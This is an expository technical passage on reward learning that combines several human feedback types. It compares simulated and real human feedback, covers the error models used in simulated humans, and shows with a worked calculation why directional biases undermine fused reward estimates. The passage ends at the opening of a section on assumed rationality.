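# Simulated and Real Humans in Tests of Reward Learning from Several Feedback Types

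## Feedback types, ways of combining them, and the two kinds of test human

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer what a person wants from their feedback. Engineers use it when an objective is hard to write in code, which happens even with simple tasks. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that has to put a peg in a hole using only camera images. A person can give feedback by demonstrating the behaviour, choosing the better of two attempts, pushing a robot back on course, scoring an attempt, or pressing the stop button. Here, fusion means learning one objective from two or more of these feedback types.

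Most tests of fusion use simulated humans. A simulated human is a program that has access to the correct objective and produces feedback from it, with or without added errors. It is cheap and repeatable, and the experimenter can check the result against the correct objective. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the newest fused learners. It tests the learner only on synthetic feedback and leaves real human feedback to future work because that feedback may contain systematic biases and inconsistencies. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) expressed much the same reservation a year earlier. The practical question is whether a fused learner that outperforms others with simulated humans also does so with real people.

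### A robot arm that should stay low

In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), Bıyık, Losey and colleagues used a task in which a robot arm has to bring its gripper to a goal on a table. The arm should stay low on the way, so that it does not knock things over, and keep clear of a box. They ran it both in simulation and on a physical robot called Fetch.

One attempt at the task is a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. A reward function gives each step a number, and the sum of these numbers over a trajectory, usually with later steps counting for less, is the return. A policy is a rule that sets the probability of each action in each state, and training a policy means searching for the rule with the highest expected return. For the arm, Bıyık and colleagues assume that the reward of a trajectory ξ is a weighted sum of three features (average distance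 to the goal, average height above the table, average distance to the box):

R(ξ) = ω · Φ(ξ)

The learner knows the features Φ and must find the weights ω. Knowing the features makes learning fast, but only if the list includes everything the person cares about. For that reason, *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) drops the list and trains neural networks to map states to rewards.

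A demonstration is a whole trajectory the person produces by guiding the robot's arm by hand or steering it from a keyboard. In a comparison, the person watches two trajectories and picks the better one; many papers call this a preference. A correction changes part of a movement the robot is already making, for instance when the arm swings up and the person pushes it back down. A rating scores a single trajectory on a scale such as 1 to 10. A stop ends the movement early.

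These types of feedback convey different things. If both trajectories in a comparison reach the goal and one is lower, the answer gives information about height but not about the goal. A stop shows that the movement was unacceptable but not what the arm should have done. A demonstration covers the goal, height and box at once, but its quality is limited by how well the person steers the arm.

### Feedback as a choice

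Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single description for all of this. Whatever the person does, treat it as a choice from a set of options, and treat the choice as roughly the best one for the reward the person has in mind. The modeller has to supply the set of options, which may be explicit (two videos on a screen) or implicit (everything the person could have done and did not). The modeller also has to supply a rule that turns each option into a robot trajectory, because the reward function applies to trajectories and not to pushes or button presses. Jeon and colleagues call this rule the grounding. For the arm, their scheme comes out like this:

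| Feedback type | Options | Trajectory that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | every trajectory the arm could have followed | the trajectory itself |
| Comparison | the two trajectories on show | the trajectory itself |
| Correction | every push possible at that moment | the robot's path, bent smoothly through the new point, with both ends fixed |
| Rating, in its simplest form | +1 or −1 | +1: the trajectory on show; −1: the one the person had expected |
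| Stop | stop, or do nothing | stop: the path so far, then standing still; nothing: the full path |

The probability of an option c then follows the Boltzmann rule:

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), with the sum over all options c′

Here r(c) is the reward of the trajectory that c stands for, and β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. If the low path is worth one unit of reward more than the high path, the person picks it 73% of the time with β = 1, over 99% with β = 5, and only about 52% with β = 0.1. Jeon and colleagues also derive the rule from a weaker premise than noisy optimizing. Among all ways of choosing whose average reward is within a set distance of the best, this rule has the most entropy, meaning it adds the fewest assumptions about everything else.

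The formula contains β and r only as a product, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. A value of β can therefore be interpreted only once the scale of the reward is fixed. Bıyık and colleagues limit the length of the weight vector to 1 and set β to 0.02 for demonstrations, while their rule for comparisons has an implicit coefficient of 1. These settings make the strong assumption that people steer robot arms very imprecisely, since a unit of reward shifts the log-odds between two options fifty times as much in a comparison as in a demonstration.

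When β is infinite, the rule becomes a set of inequalities, and we can ask how much each feedback type could reveal about the reward at best. A comparison cuts the space of possible weights in two and keeps one side, so it yields at most one bit, as Bıyık and colleagues note. In the gridworld that Jeon and colleagues draw, a demonstration rules out more reward functions than a comparison does. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons leave less ambiguity than demonstrations or corrections. The two results are compatible, despite appearances, because the proof concerns the complete set of comparisons, which a person with only ten minutes will not supply. That set gives more information because comparisons can rank any two trajectories, while a demonstration or correction only ranks trajectories from the same starting state.

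The scheme fits some feedback types better than others. For demonstrations, the set of options is huge or infinite, so *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) works with orderings of trajectories instead. Other papers split the demonstration into single actions and apply the Boltzmann rule at each step. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) does this because nobody can choose a whole trajectory in advance when the outcomes of actions are partly random. Mehta and Losey compare each demonstration with slightly distorted copies of itself, and Metz and colleagues compare it with random behaviour.

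Models of stops vary even more. The table treats a stop as a yes-or-no decision. Ghosal and colleagues have the person look at the robot's entire planned path and pick the best moment to end it. Baur and colleagues assume that the chance of a stop at each moment rises with the mistakes accumulated so far, though older mistakes can count for less. For ratings, they assume that the person has a hidden, noisy sense of quality, divided into marks by thresholds that may be unevenly spaced. Metz and colleagues instead fit the reward model directly to the numerical rating. Two papers that report on "stops" or "ratings" may therefore have tested quite different assumptions about people.

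### From many answers to one reward function

Once every feedback type has a probability rule, combining them is a multiplication. The learner starts with a prior over reward functions and multiplies it by the probability of each piece of feedback:

P(r | all feedback) ∝ P(r) × P(c₁ | r) × P(c₂ | r) × … × P(cₙ | r)

Each factor can have its own options, grounding and β. Multiplying the factors is valid if the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, meaning that once the reward function is known, an error in one answer carries no information about errors in the next. For demonstrations, Bıyık and colleagues explain, this means that the person ignores their earlier demonstrations when giving a new one.

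Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely at first. Under one, the low path is worth one unit more than the high path; under the other, height does not matter. With β = 1, a single choice of the low path raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 59%, and ten such choices raise it to 98%. But if the person chooses the low path each time because part of the high path is out of view, the ten answers share one cause. Together they provide little more evidence than one answer, or none at all, yet the formula still gives 98%. Because this systematic gap repeats in the same direction, more data does not average it out. It can also affect several feedback types. Someone who misjudges the height of the gripper will probably do so when demonstrating, correcting and rating, so a second feedback type raises confidence without adding much information.

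The product also leaves out what Jeon and colleagues call the meta-choice, which is the person's choice of feedback type. If people are free to choose how they respond, choosing a stop over a correction is itself evidence about the reward.

Published learners combine feedback types in about five ways.

- **Joint posterior.** The learner applies the product above, or an approximation to it, to all feedback at once. Baur and colleagues do this with neural networks, and present it as a way to avoid setting the weight of each feedback type by hand.
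- **Demonstrations first, comparisons after.** Demonstrations give a rough belief about the weights, and the learner then picks comparisons to refine it. This is the method of Bıyık and colleagues, which they call DemPref.
- **Weighted losses.** Each feedback type contributes a training penalty, and the learner minimizes the sum. In Mehta and Losey's version, the number of trajectory pairs sampled for each type sets its weight.
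- **Averaging.** Each feedback type trains a reward model of its own, and the learner averages their outputs, as Metz and colleagues do, either equally or with less weight on the uncertain ones.
- **Active choice of type.** The learner works out which feedback type should reduce its uncertainty most and requests that one. Jeon and colleagues give the formula, and Ghosal and colleagues tested it with a separate β for each type.

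The ways of combining feedback overlap more than their names suggest. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so DemPref also ends in a joint posterior; the order matters only because the demonstrations help to choose better questions. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, if people demonstrate according to the Boltzmann rule, asking questions after the demonstrations yields at least as much information as asking them before. A joint posterior does not entirely remove hand-set weights either, because a feedback type with a higher β has more influence on the result, and somebody has to choose or estimate that β. Baur and colleagues acknowledge that such noise parameters remain, but argue that they at least describe the person giving the feedback, whereas the weight of a loss term is arbitrary. Their objection to averaging is harder to answer. Reward models from separate training runs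 can have different scales, so averaging their outputs gives a number with little meaning.

### What an experimenter can measure

With a simulated human the experimenter fixes the true reward, so scoring is straightforward. The most direct score is regret, the true reward lost by optimizing the learned reward instead of the true one:

regret = R(best trajectory) − R(trajectory the robot learned), both under the true reward

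Many papers instead report the return under the true reward, which gives the same information without the subtraction. Baur and colleagues rescale this return so that a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100. A policy trained on a learned reward can score above 100, because the one trained on the true reward is only approximately optimal.

Both scores depend on behaviour in one environment, and Gleave and colleagues show how that can mislead. If the shortest way to the goal happens to be a low one, a learned reward that ignores height will still produce a perfect movement and zero regret. With an obstacle in the way, the arm may go over the top. The opposite mistake also occurs when the learned reward is right but the training of the policy fails, and the poor score is wrongly attributed to the reward.

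Other measures compare the learned reward function directly with the true one. If both are weighted sums of the same known features, one such measure is the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Bıyık and colleagues average this cosine over samples from the learner's belief and call the result alignment. Alignment requires a shared list of features, so it does not work for a neural network that maps raw states to rewards.

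The EPIC distance of Gleave and colleagues covers the general case. It first removes potential shaping from both reward functions. Potential shaping is reward of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for a move from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ here is any function of the state. Such shaping never changes which policy is best. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two resulting functions over a chosen distribution of state changes, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It runs from 0 to 1, and a distance of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. *STARC* (2023), a later framework for such measures, restates EPIC as half the distance between the two functions after shaping is removed and they are rescaled.

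A small EPIC distance guarantees small regret, even if the environment later behaves differently, provided that the distribution used to compute the distance covers what the best policies do. The bound on regret is 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where D is the distance, ‖R‖ the size of the true reward and K a penalty for poor coverage. With γ = 0.99 this is 1,600 K‖R‖D, which is too loose to be very informative at the moderate distances that experiments tend to report. A large distance does not guarantee large regret, because even a very wrong reward causes no regret in an environment where actions make no difference.

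None of these scores can be computed for a real participant who pursues their own goal, because nobody can observe that person's true reward. Experimenters ask for opinions instead. Bıyık and colleagues had people watch the trained robot and respond on a seven-point scale to statements such as "The robot did what I wanted", and also asked which of two systems had done the task better. These answers matter because the aim is to satisfy people, but they depend on the quality of the policy training and how annoying the session was, as well as on the quality of the learned reward.

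The alternative is a test in which the experimenter tells participants which reward function to pursue and scores the result against it, so regret can again be computed. Ghosal and colleagues did this in a small gridworld study with seven people, each of whom gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The method is less realistic, and they admit that it supposes one can "incept" a reward function into somebody's head. Tests with assigned goals can capture slips of the hand and errors of judgement, but not the behaviour of people who are unsure what they want, or whose demonstrations differ from what they would like to see the robot do.

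Some assigned goals are also vaguer than others. In one of the Fetch studies, participants were told that the gripper should get as close to the goal as possible, avoid the block and stay low. These instructions specify which features matter and in which direction, but not how to trade height against distance. With no single set of true weights to compute regret from, the evaluation had to rely on the participants' ratings.

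Even a well-scored user study can confirm that combining feedback types helps only if it includes the condition the claim compares against. To test whether demonstrations plus comparisons beat comparisons alone, a study needs a group or session that uses comparisons alone. The Fetch study that compared DemPref with learning from demonstrations had no such condition. It can show that people do better with DemPref than with demonstrations only, but evidence on whether the demonstration contributed anything has to come from the simulations in the same paper.

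A combined learner that receives the full amount of every feedback type may perform better simply because it has more data. Mehta and Losey control for this in simulation by giving every method six interactions, divided evenly among the types. Baur and colleagues give the combined learner the full amount of each type in their main experiments and hold the total fixed in a separate experiment.

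## How simulated humans are built and which errors they are given

The simplest simulated human, called a scripted oracle, makes no mistakes. It adds up the true reward in each of two short clips and picks the clip with the higher total. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used one alongside human contractors to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. Their oracle reports a tie when the totals are equal, which is fairly common in Atari games because a clip of a second or two often contains no reward.

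Even this program took account of what people can see. The original robot tasks penalize large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because people cannot see torques in a video.

Metz and colleagues describe the 2017 oracle as one that switches 10% of its labels, but this is a misreading. The oracle makes no errors. The 10% belongs to the learner, which assumes that a person answers at random one time in ten. Half of those random answers will be right by luck, so the learner expects about 5% wrong answers on even the easiest pairs:

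P(clip 1 preferred) = 0.9 × (Boltzmann probability) + 0.05

The adjustment accounts for the fact that people sometimes slip even when the answer is obvious. It also limits how much one slip can distort the learned reward. Suppose the learned reward puts clip 1 ahead by 10 units and the person chooses clip 2 by mistake. Under the plain Boltzmann rule, the training penalty for that answer (minus the logarithm of its probability) is about 10. With the adjustment, it cannot exceed about 3.

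### The B-Pref teacher

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, argued that tests with a perfect oracle are unrealistic and wrote a simulated human with adjustable injected errors, meaning errors that the experimenter chooses and programs in. They call it a teacher. It receives two clips of H steps each and works through four rules:

1. If neither clip reaches a total reward of δ_skip, the teacher gives no answer and the learner discards the pair.
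2. If the two totals differ by less than δ_equal, the teacher answers "equal", which the learner treats as half a vote for each clip.
3. Otherwise the teacher picks a clip by the Boltzmann rule with coefficient β, but scores each clip by a weighted total of its rewards r_t, G = Σ γ^(H−t) · r_t.
4. With probability ε, the teacher reverses its choice.

The discount γ gives the last step of a clip a weight of 1, the step before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on. Lee and colleagues call this myopia and include it because a person may remember the end of a clip best. Rules 1 and 2 use undiscounted totals, so even a teacher that gives little weight to the beginning of a clip identifies exactly when two clips are tied or both worthless.

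The benchmark has six standard teachers. One is a perfect oracle, and each of the others changes one of its settings: β = 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, a positive skip threshold, or a positive threshold for "equal". The teacher with ε = 0.1 flips 10% of its labels. Changing one setting at a time isolates its effect, though Lee and colleagues concede that no single change may match real human behaviour. Their code also allows several changes at once.

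β and ε both produce random errors, but in different places. This is how often each teacher picks the better clip, with no discounting:

| Gap between the two totals | β = 1 | β = 5 | 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 62% | 90% |
| 1 | 73% | 99% | 90% |
| 3 | 95% | over 99.9% | 90% |

The Boltzmann teacher makes most of its errors on pairs where the choice hardly matters, while the flipping teacher is equally likely to be wrong whether one robot falls over or the two walks are nearly identical. The Boltzmann teacher is less accurate than the flipping teacher when the gap between the options is below about 2.2 at β = 1, or about 0.44 at β = 5. Neither is noisier in general, so a learner's robustness to one is weak evidence that it is robust to the other.

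The table also depends on how the program measures the gap. Baur and colleagues set β to 5 for comparisons but apply it to the average reward per step. In their gridworlds, where clips last ten steps, a gap of 1 in total reward is a gap of 0.1 per step, and their simulated human picks the better clip 62% of the time. In their other environments, where clips last 32 steps, it does so 54% of the time. The B-Pref formula with β = 5 would give 99% in both cases.

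Discounting causes a different kind of error. Take two clips with step rewards (3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2). The totals are 3 and 2, so the first clip is better. A teacher that halves the weight of each earlier step uses weights of ¼, ½ and 1, which gives the clips scores of 0.75 and 2. Without other noise, it picks the worse clip every time. With β = 1, it does so 78% of the time, and taking the majority of three answers raises this error rate to 87%. For the teacher with 10% flips, a majority of three lowers the error rate from 10% to 3%.

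The benchmark's γ = 0.9 is much milder. It gives these two clips scores of 2.43 and 2, in the right order, and only a γ below about 0.82 reverses them. It has more effect in longer clips. Over 50 steps, the last ten carry 65% of the weight. Even then, the teacher misranks two clips only when their good moments come at different times. If each clip has a steady reward, the teacher ranks them correctly at any γ. A learner can therefore pass the myopia test because the task contains few pairs that trigger the bias.

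### Six feedback types from one true reward

B-Pref covers only comparisons, but Metz and colleagues wrote a generator for six feedback types: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. It relies on expert policies, which are trained directly on the true reward. For each environment, the generator collects clips of up to 50 steps from 20 saved stages in the training of four experts, so the clips range from clumsy to skilled. The main experiments use 10,000 clips.

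For **ratings**, the generator computes each clip's discounted return and divides the range of returns into ten bins of equal width. If returns run from 0 to 100, a clip with a return of 47 gets a 5. The bins can hold different numbers of clips, so if most clips are poor, most ratings will be low. For **comparisons**, the generator uses the same returns but leaves out pairs whose returns differ by less than 10% of the standard deviation, which are the pairs a person would find hardest.

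For **corrections**, the generator resets the environment to the state where a clip began and runs each expert from there. If the best result beats the original clip, the two clips together form the correction. The expert's clip on its own becomes a **demonstration**. The expert replaces the entire movement, whereas a person might just push a robot arm down a few centimetres. Corrections and demonstrations also contain the same trajectories, so an expert's weaknesses appear in both.

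For **descriptions**, the k-means algorithm groups all the state-action pairs into as many clusters of similar pairs as there are clips. Each cluster's label is its average true reward. To give the same feedback, a person would have to make accurate statements like "situations of this kind are worth 0.7" for thousands of situations. Descriptions give the learner almost direct access to the reward function, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting them from real people would be difficult. For the sixth feedback type, the simulated human only indicates which of two clusters has the higher reward.

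One number sets the amount of noise for every feedback type. The paper calls it β, but a larger value makes the feedback less reliable, the opposite of a rationality coefficient, so the formulas here use s:

- Noisy rating = rating + Gaussian noise with standard deviation 10·s
- Noisy description = cluster reward + Gaussian noise with standard deviation s × (highest − lowest cluster reward)
- Noisy demonstration = each recorded state and action + Gaussian noise with standard deviation s × (its usual spread in the data)

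For comparisons, the generator adds noise to the rewards and picks the clip with the higher noisy reward. Most errors therefore occur on pairs of clips with similar rewards, as with the Boltzmann rule.

The Gaussians are truncated, so they exclude values beyond set limits. As printed, the limits for ratings are 1 and 10 and apply to the noise itself, which would raise every rating. They make more sense as limits on the final rating. On that reading, the noise slightly biases ratings at the ends of the scale, because a clip that deserves a 10 can't be rated any higher and one that deserves a 1 can't be rated any lower. With s = 0.1, their average ratings are about 9.2 and 1.8. The average ratings keep the clips in the same order, but bring the best and worst closer together.

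Noise in demonstrations is harder to interpret. The generator adds it to the recording of a good trajectory, so one state may no longer lead to the next. This resembles a faulty sensor more than a person who steers badly, whose trajectory would be poor but still physically possible.

Metz and colleagues describe the scheme as adding noise to the underlying reward, which then affects all the feedback, but in their formulas each feedback type draws its own noise and the types share only s. They call the Gaussian assumption simple and recommend fitting the noise to measurements of people. Their main concern about the generator is that ratings and descriptions come from the true reward, while demonstrations and corrections come from experts that may not behave optimally.

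They also explored a version in which ratings depend on how well the robot did compared with what was possible:

gap = V(first state) − [discounted reward in the clip + γ^H · V(last state)]

Here V is an expert's estimate of the future reward available from a state, and γ is again the discount on later rewards. Suppose a robot walks straight towards a goal worth 10 points, the clip ends just before it arrives, and there is no discounting. The clip contains no reward, so a rating based on returns gives it the same score as a clip of a robot standing still. But V is 10 at both ends, so the gap is zero and the clip gets the top rating. Metz and colleagues consider ratings based on the gap closer to how people rate, since people judge against their expectations. In locomotion tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, the choice between the two ratings made little difference because the expert's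 estimate hardly changed between the beginning and end of a clip.

### Marks with thresholds, and stops with a memory

Baur and colleagues simulate ratings and stops with probability models instead of adding noise to a correct answer. Their simulated human has five marks, separated by four cutpoints ψ₁ to ψ₄ on the reward scale. A clip with an average reward per step of R receives mark k with probability

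P(mark = k) = F(ψₖ − R) − F(ψₖ₋₁ − R)

where F(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), ψ₀ is minus infinity and ψ₅ is plus infinity. If the cutpoints are 0, 1, 2 and 3, a clip with R = 2.5 ought to get a 4. It does so only 24% of the time, and gets a 5 in 38% of cases. If the cutpoints were ten units apart, a clip midway between two of them would get the right mark 99% of the time. The noise is the same in both cases, so the spacing of the cutpoints determines how reliable the ratings are. Baur and colleagues put the cutpoints at the 20th, 40th, 60th and 80th percentiles of the clips' rewards. Simulated raters are therefore more reliable in an environment where rewards vary widely than in one where they are bunched together, although no one chose to make them so.

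The model for stops uses a hazard rate, the probability of a stop at the current step given that none has happened yet. Let Δₜ be the regret at step t, the long-run reward lost by taking the robot's action instead of the best one. The program keeps a running total of these mistakes and turns it into a hazard:

Mₜ = ρ · Mₜ₋₁ + Δₜ

hazard at step t = 1 − exp(−λ · Mₜ)

The factor ρ controls how much of the past the simulated human remembers, and λ controls how strict it is. In the experiments, ρ is 0.1 and λ is 1/M_ref, where M_ref is the median across clips of the highest running total. If the robot makes one mistake of size M_ref and is otherwise perfect, the hazard is 63% at that step, 10% at the next and 1% at the one after. With these settings, the simulated human reacts to a large mistake almost immediately or not at all, and small mistakes hardly accumulate.

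This simulated human also never stops a robot that has made no mistake, because the hazard is then zero. In Ghosal and colleagues' model, the person sees the planned path and may end it just before something goes wrong. The same accident can therefore lead to a stop after it in the first model but before it in the second.

Baur and colleagues simulate demonstrations by choosing each action with the Boltzmann rule, using β = 10 in gridworlds and 5 elsewhere. In their main experiments, the learner interprets feedback with essentially the same formulas that generated it. This is a sensible way to check that the method works, but it leaves out the main difficulty with real people, which is that nobody knows the formula that generates their feedback.

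A separate robustness test changes the simulated human while the learner keeps its old assumptions:

- For comparisons, β falls to 0.01 while the learner assumes 5. When one clip is better by a full unit per step, the answers are right 50.2% of the time and the learner expects 99%.
- For demonstrations, β falls to 0.1 while the learner assumes 10.
- For ratings, the program adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.
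- For stops, it lowers the strictness. After a mistake of size M_ref the chance of an immediate stop is 10%, and the learner expects 86%.

These changes are severe, and the first makes comparisons almost useless, but the first three add randomness without favouring any particular wrong answer. Lower strictness biases the learner towards overrating behaviour, because a learner that models the supervisor as strict counts the lack of a stop as evidence of good behaviour.

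### Biases in planning

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, put the error earlier in the process, at the point where a person works out what to do. They start from the Bellman update, a standard way to calculate how much future reward each state offers:

V(s) ← max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], summed over next states s′

The value of a state is the reward for the best next action plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the states that action might lead to. A program repeats this calculation until the values settle, and a simulated rational person then takes the action with the highest value. Chan and colleagues simulate different biases by changing one part of the formula at a time.

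**Myopia** is simulated by lowering the discount factor γ. Suppose one path gives a reward of 1 immediately and another gives 10 after five steps. With γ = 0.99, the delayed reward is worth 9.5, so the person waits for it. With γ = 0.5, it is worth 0.3, so the person takes the 1. In another version, γ stays the same but the person looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. Myopia in B-Pref is almost the reverse, because the teacher neglects the beginning of a clip it has already seen, so two papers that report robustness to "myopic" humans may have tested different things.

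**Extremal bias** changes how rewards add up. The bracket in the update becomes

max{ r, (1 − α) · r + α · V(s′) }

At α = 1, the simulated person cares only about the step with the highest reward. They prefer step rewards of (3, 0, 0) to (2, 2, 2), even though the second sequence has a higher total (6 versus 3). Chan and colleagues base this on research into duration neglect, the tendency to judge an experience by its peak and ignore how long it lasted.

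**Optimism and pessimism** change the person's beliefs about chance. The person replaces the true probability of each next state with

P_ω(s′ | s, a) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) · exp(ω · [r + γV(s′)])

A simulated human overestimates the chance of good outcomes when ω is positive and of bad outcomes when it is negative. For example, a shortcut across ice might be worth 2 if it works and 0 if it fails, with equal chances, so its expected value is 1. A safe route is worth 1.5. A person with ω = 1 believes the shortcut will work 88% of the time, values it at 1.76 and takes it. If every action has only one possible result, there are no probabilities to distort, so optimistic simulated humans are a meaningful test only in environments with some randomness.

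Other changes in the family include an exaggerated sense of control over random events, loss aversion and hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls faster with delay in the near future than in the far future. All of these biases affect planning, so they directly produce demonstrations. To get other feedback types, Ghosal and colleagues used a Boltzmann rule with β = 1 to choose demonstrations, comparisons and stops from the biased value functions for myopia, extremal bias and optimism or pessimism. One bias could therefore affect all three feedback types, but they tested each bias on one type at a time.

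Chan and colleagues simulated biased people rather than recruiting them because experimenters cannot assign a bias to a participant, and real people have a mixture of biases, some of which nobody has identified yet. Identifying a participant's bias is also circular, because the experimenter must know what the person wants, and working that out from the person's behaviour or own reports requires already knowing the bias.

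### Generators from 2026

Some recent work on language models focuses on directional error. *ABC-Align* (2026) includes a synthetic experiment in which the true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features, with weights w. One simulated annotator compares two items using w plus Gaussian noise. Another, the biased teacher, uses w + μv, where v is a random unit vector fixed for the whole trial and μ sets the strength of the bias. If μv is as long as w and at right angles to it, the teacher disagrees with the true reward on a quarter of all pairs, and in each of those pairs it prefers the item with more of v.

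The random noise in the same experiment is very mild by comparison. *ABC-Align* describes about 30% of pairs as ambiguous, meaning that noise could change the label. But the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, while a typical gap between two items is about 6.3, so the noise would change only 2% to 3% of the labels.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) uses training data with three biased responses and one unbiased response to each question, so a learner that trusts all the responses equally will learn the bias. The proposed method varies the rationality parameter β instead of keeping it constant.

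Another approach uses simulated users whose errors nobody programmed. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared such users with people who ranked responses from language models. Both groups favoured longer and more sycophantic responses to a similar degree, but a response's position on the screen influenced the simulated users far more than it influenced people. The experimenter cannot simply set this kind of bias to zero, as they could with an injected error.

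### Which errors can mislead a fused learner

The most dangerous errors for fusion are directional and carry over from one feedback type to another, like the misjudged gripper height. The generators of Metz and colleagues and Baur and colleagues cover the most feedback types, but nearly all of the errors they inject are random and drawn separately for each type. This favours fusion, because independent errors tend to cancel out when a learner combines sources. The clearly directional errors come from programs that produce only comparisons, or from planning biases that Ghosal and colleagues tested on one feedback type at a time.

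| Recipe | Random or directional | Depends on the query? | Linked across feedback types? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted oracle, Christiano and colleagues | no errors | no | comparisons only |
| β = 1, Lee and colleagues | random | yes, most errors on close pairs | comparisons only |
| 10% flips, Lee and colleagues | random | no | comparisons only |
| Skipped and "equal" answers, Lee and colleagues | no wrong choices, but less information | yes, on poor or close pairs | comparisons only |
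| Discounting of earlier steps, Lee and colleagues | directional, towards clips that end well | yes, when good moments come at different times | comparisons only |
| Gaussian noise, Metz and colleagues | random, with extreme ratings pulled inwards | yes for comparisons and for ratings near the ends of the scale | same noise level but separate draws; demonstrations and corrections share expert trajectories |
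| Probability models, Baur and colleagues | random; directional when stops are rarer than the learner expects | yes | no, independent once the reward is known |
| Planning biases, Chan and colleagues | directional | yes, and on the environment | possible through one biased value function |
| Shifted weights, *ABC-Align* | directional | yes, when the items differ along v | comparisons only |

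## What theory predicts when the model of human error is wrong

Directional errors can do more harm in fusion than their size suggests. A calculation with a single reward weight is enough to show why.

### Noise averages out and bias does not

Suppose the weight measures how much a person cares about keeping the robot arm low. Demonstrations give an estimate of it with a standard deviation of 0.4, and comparisons give one with a standard deviation of 0.2. The errors are independent and average zero. The usual way to combine such estimates is precision weighting, where each estimate counts in proportion to one over its variance:

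- demonstrations: 1/0.4² = 6.25, or 20% of the total
- comparisons: 1/0.2² = 25, or 80% of the total
- standard deviation of the fused estimate: √(1/31.25) = 0.179

Comparisons alone give 0.2, so adding a source that is twice as noisy still helps. A joint posterior does essentially the same thing when the uncertainty is roughly Gaussian.

Now suppose that the demonstrations also overstate the weight by 0.6 on average, perhaps because people steer more cautiously than they want the robot to move. The learner doesn't know this and still gives demonstrations 20% of the weight, which shifts the fused estimate by 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The typical (root-mean-square) error becomes √(0.179² + 0.12²) = 0.215, which is worse than ignoring the demonstrations altogether. Collecting more of both feedback types widens the difference:

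| Amount of data | Comparisons alone | Fused, no shift | Fused, demonstrations off by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 0.200 | 0.179 | 0.215 |
| ten times | 0.063 | 0.057 | 0.133 |
| a hundred times | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.121 |

The random part of the error shrinks with more data, but the 0.12 bias does not. With ten times the data, the learner's reported standard deviation falls to 0.057, and its 95% interval contains the true weight only about 44% of the time.

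Fusion beats comparisons alone as long as the shift is below √(0.2² + 0.4²) = 0.45. With ten times the data, this limit falls to 0.14, so the same bias can leave fusion ahead in a small study and behind in a large one. A simulation with independent noise has zero shift by construction, so it will show fusion ahead at every amount of data and cannot reveal this effect.

Statisticians have studied the same problem in other fields. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (2022) compares every combination with the conservative alternative of using the unbiased estimate alone. If the analyst knows the size of the bias but not its direction, a formula in *Estimands and their Estimators for Clinical Trials Impacted by the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022) gives the best weight for the biased source. For the robot arm, this weight is 0.2²/(0.2² + 0.4² +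 0.6²), or 7%, which reduces the error only slightly, from 0.2 with the unbiased estimate alone to 0.193. With ten times the data, the best weight is 1% and the improvement almost disappears.

If the size of the bias is unknown, the analyst can check whether the two estimates disagree. A pretest estimator combines them only if the difference is not statistically significant, while soft-thresholding limits how far the biased estimate can pull the result. *Introducing the b-value* (Lin, Bickel and Ding, 2026) found that soft-thresholding has a lower worst-case risk than pretesting or precision weighting. But these methods require knowing which source is unbiased, and reward learning may have no unbiased source. If demonstrations and comparisons both overstate the weight by 0.6, the two estimates agree and the fused error is 0.63.

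The closest result for reward learning comes from Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*. In each of K episodes, M sources compare the learner's trajectory with a reference trajectory. Each source may depart from the ideal answer probabilities, but its departures add up to at most ω over all episodes. The best possible total regret over the K episodes then grows roughly like

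√(K/M) + ω

Extra sources reduce only the first term. Without constants and logarithms, that term is 100 with one source and 50 with four when the number of episodes, K, is 10,000. If ω is 50, sources beyond the fourth help little. A learner that pools all answers as if they were unbiased has a regret of about ω√K in the worst case, which is 5,000 in this example.

An ω of 50 is also demanding, since it allows an average error of only half a percentage point per answer. A systematic gap of five percentage points on every question would make ω equal to 0.05K, and total regret could then rise in proportion to the number of episodes. All the sources that Shi and colleagues study give comparisons, so applying the result to a mixture of feedback types is an extrapolation.

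### Why it is safer to assume too little rationality

In a Boltzmann model, the assumed rationality coefficient β̂ plays much of the role that precision plays above. Ghosal and colleagues give three propositions to support their advice on setting β̂.

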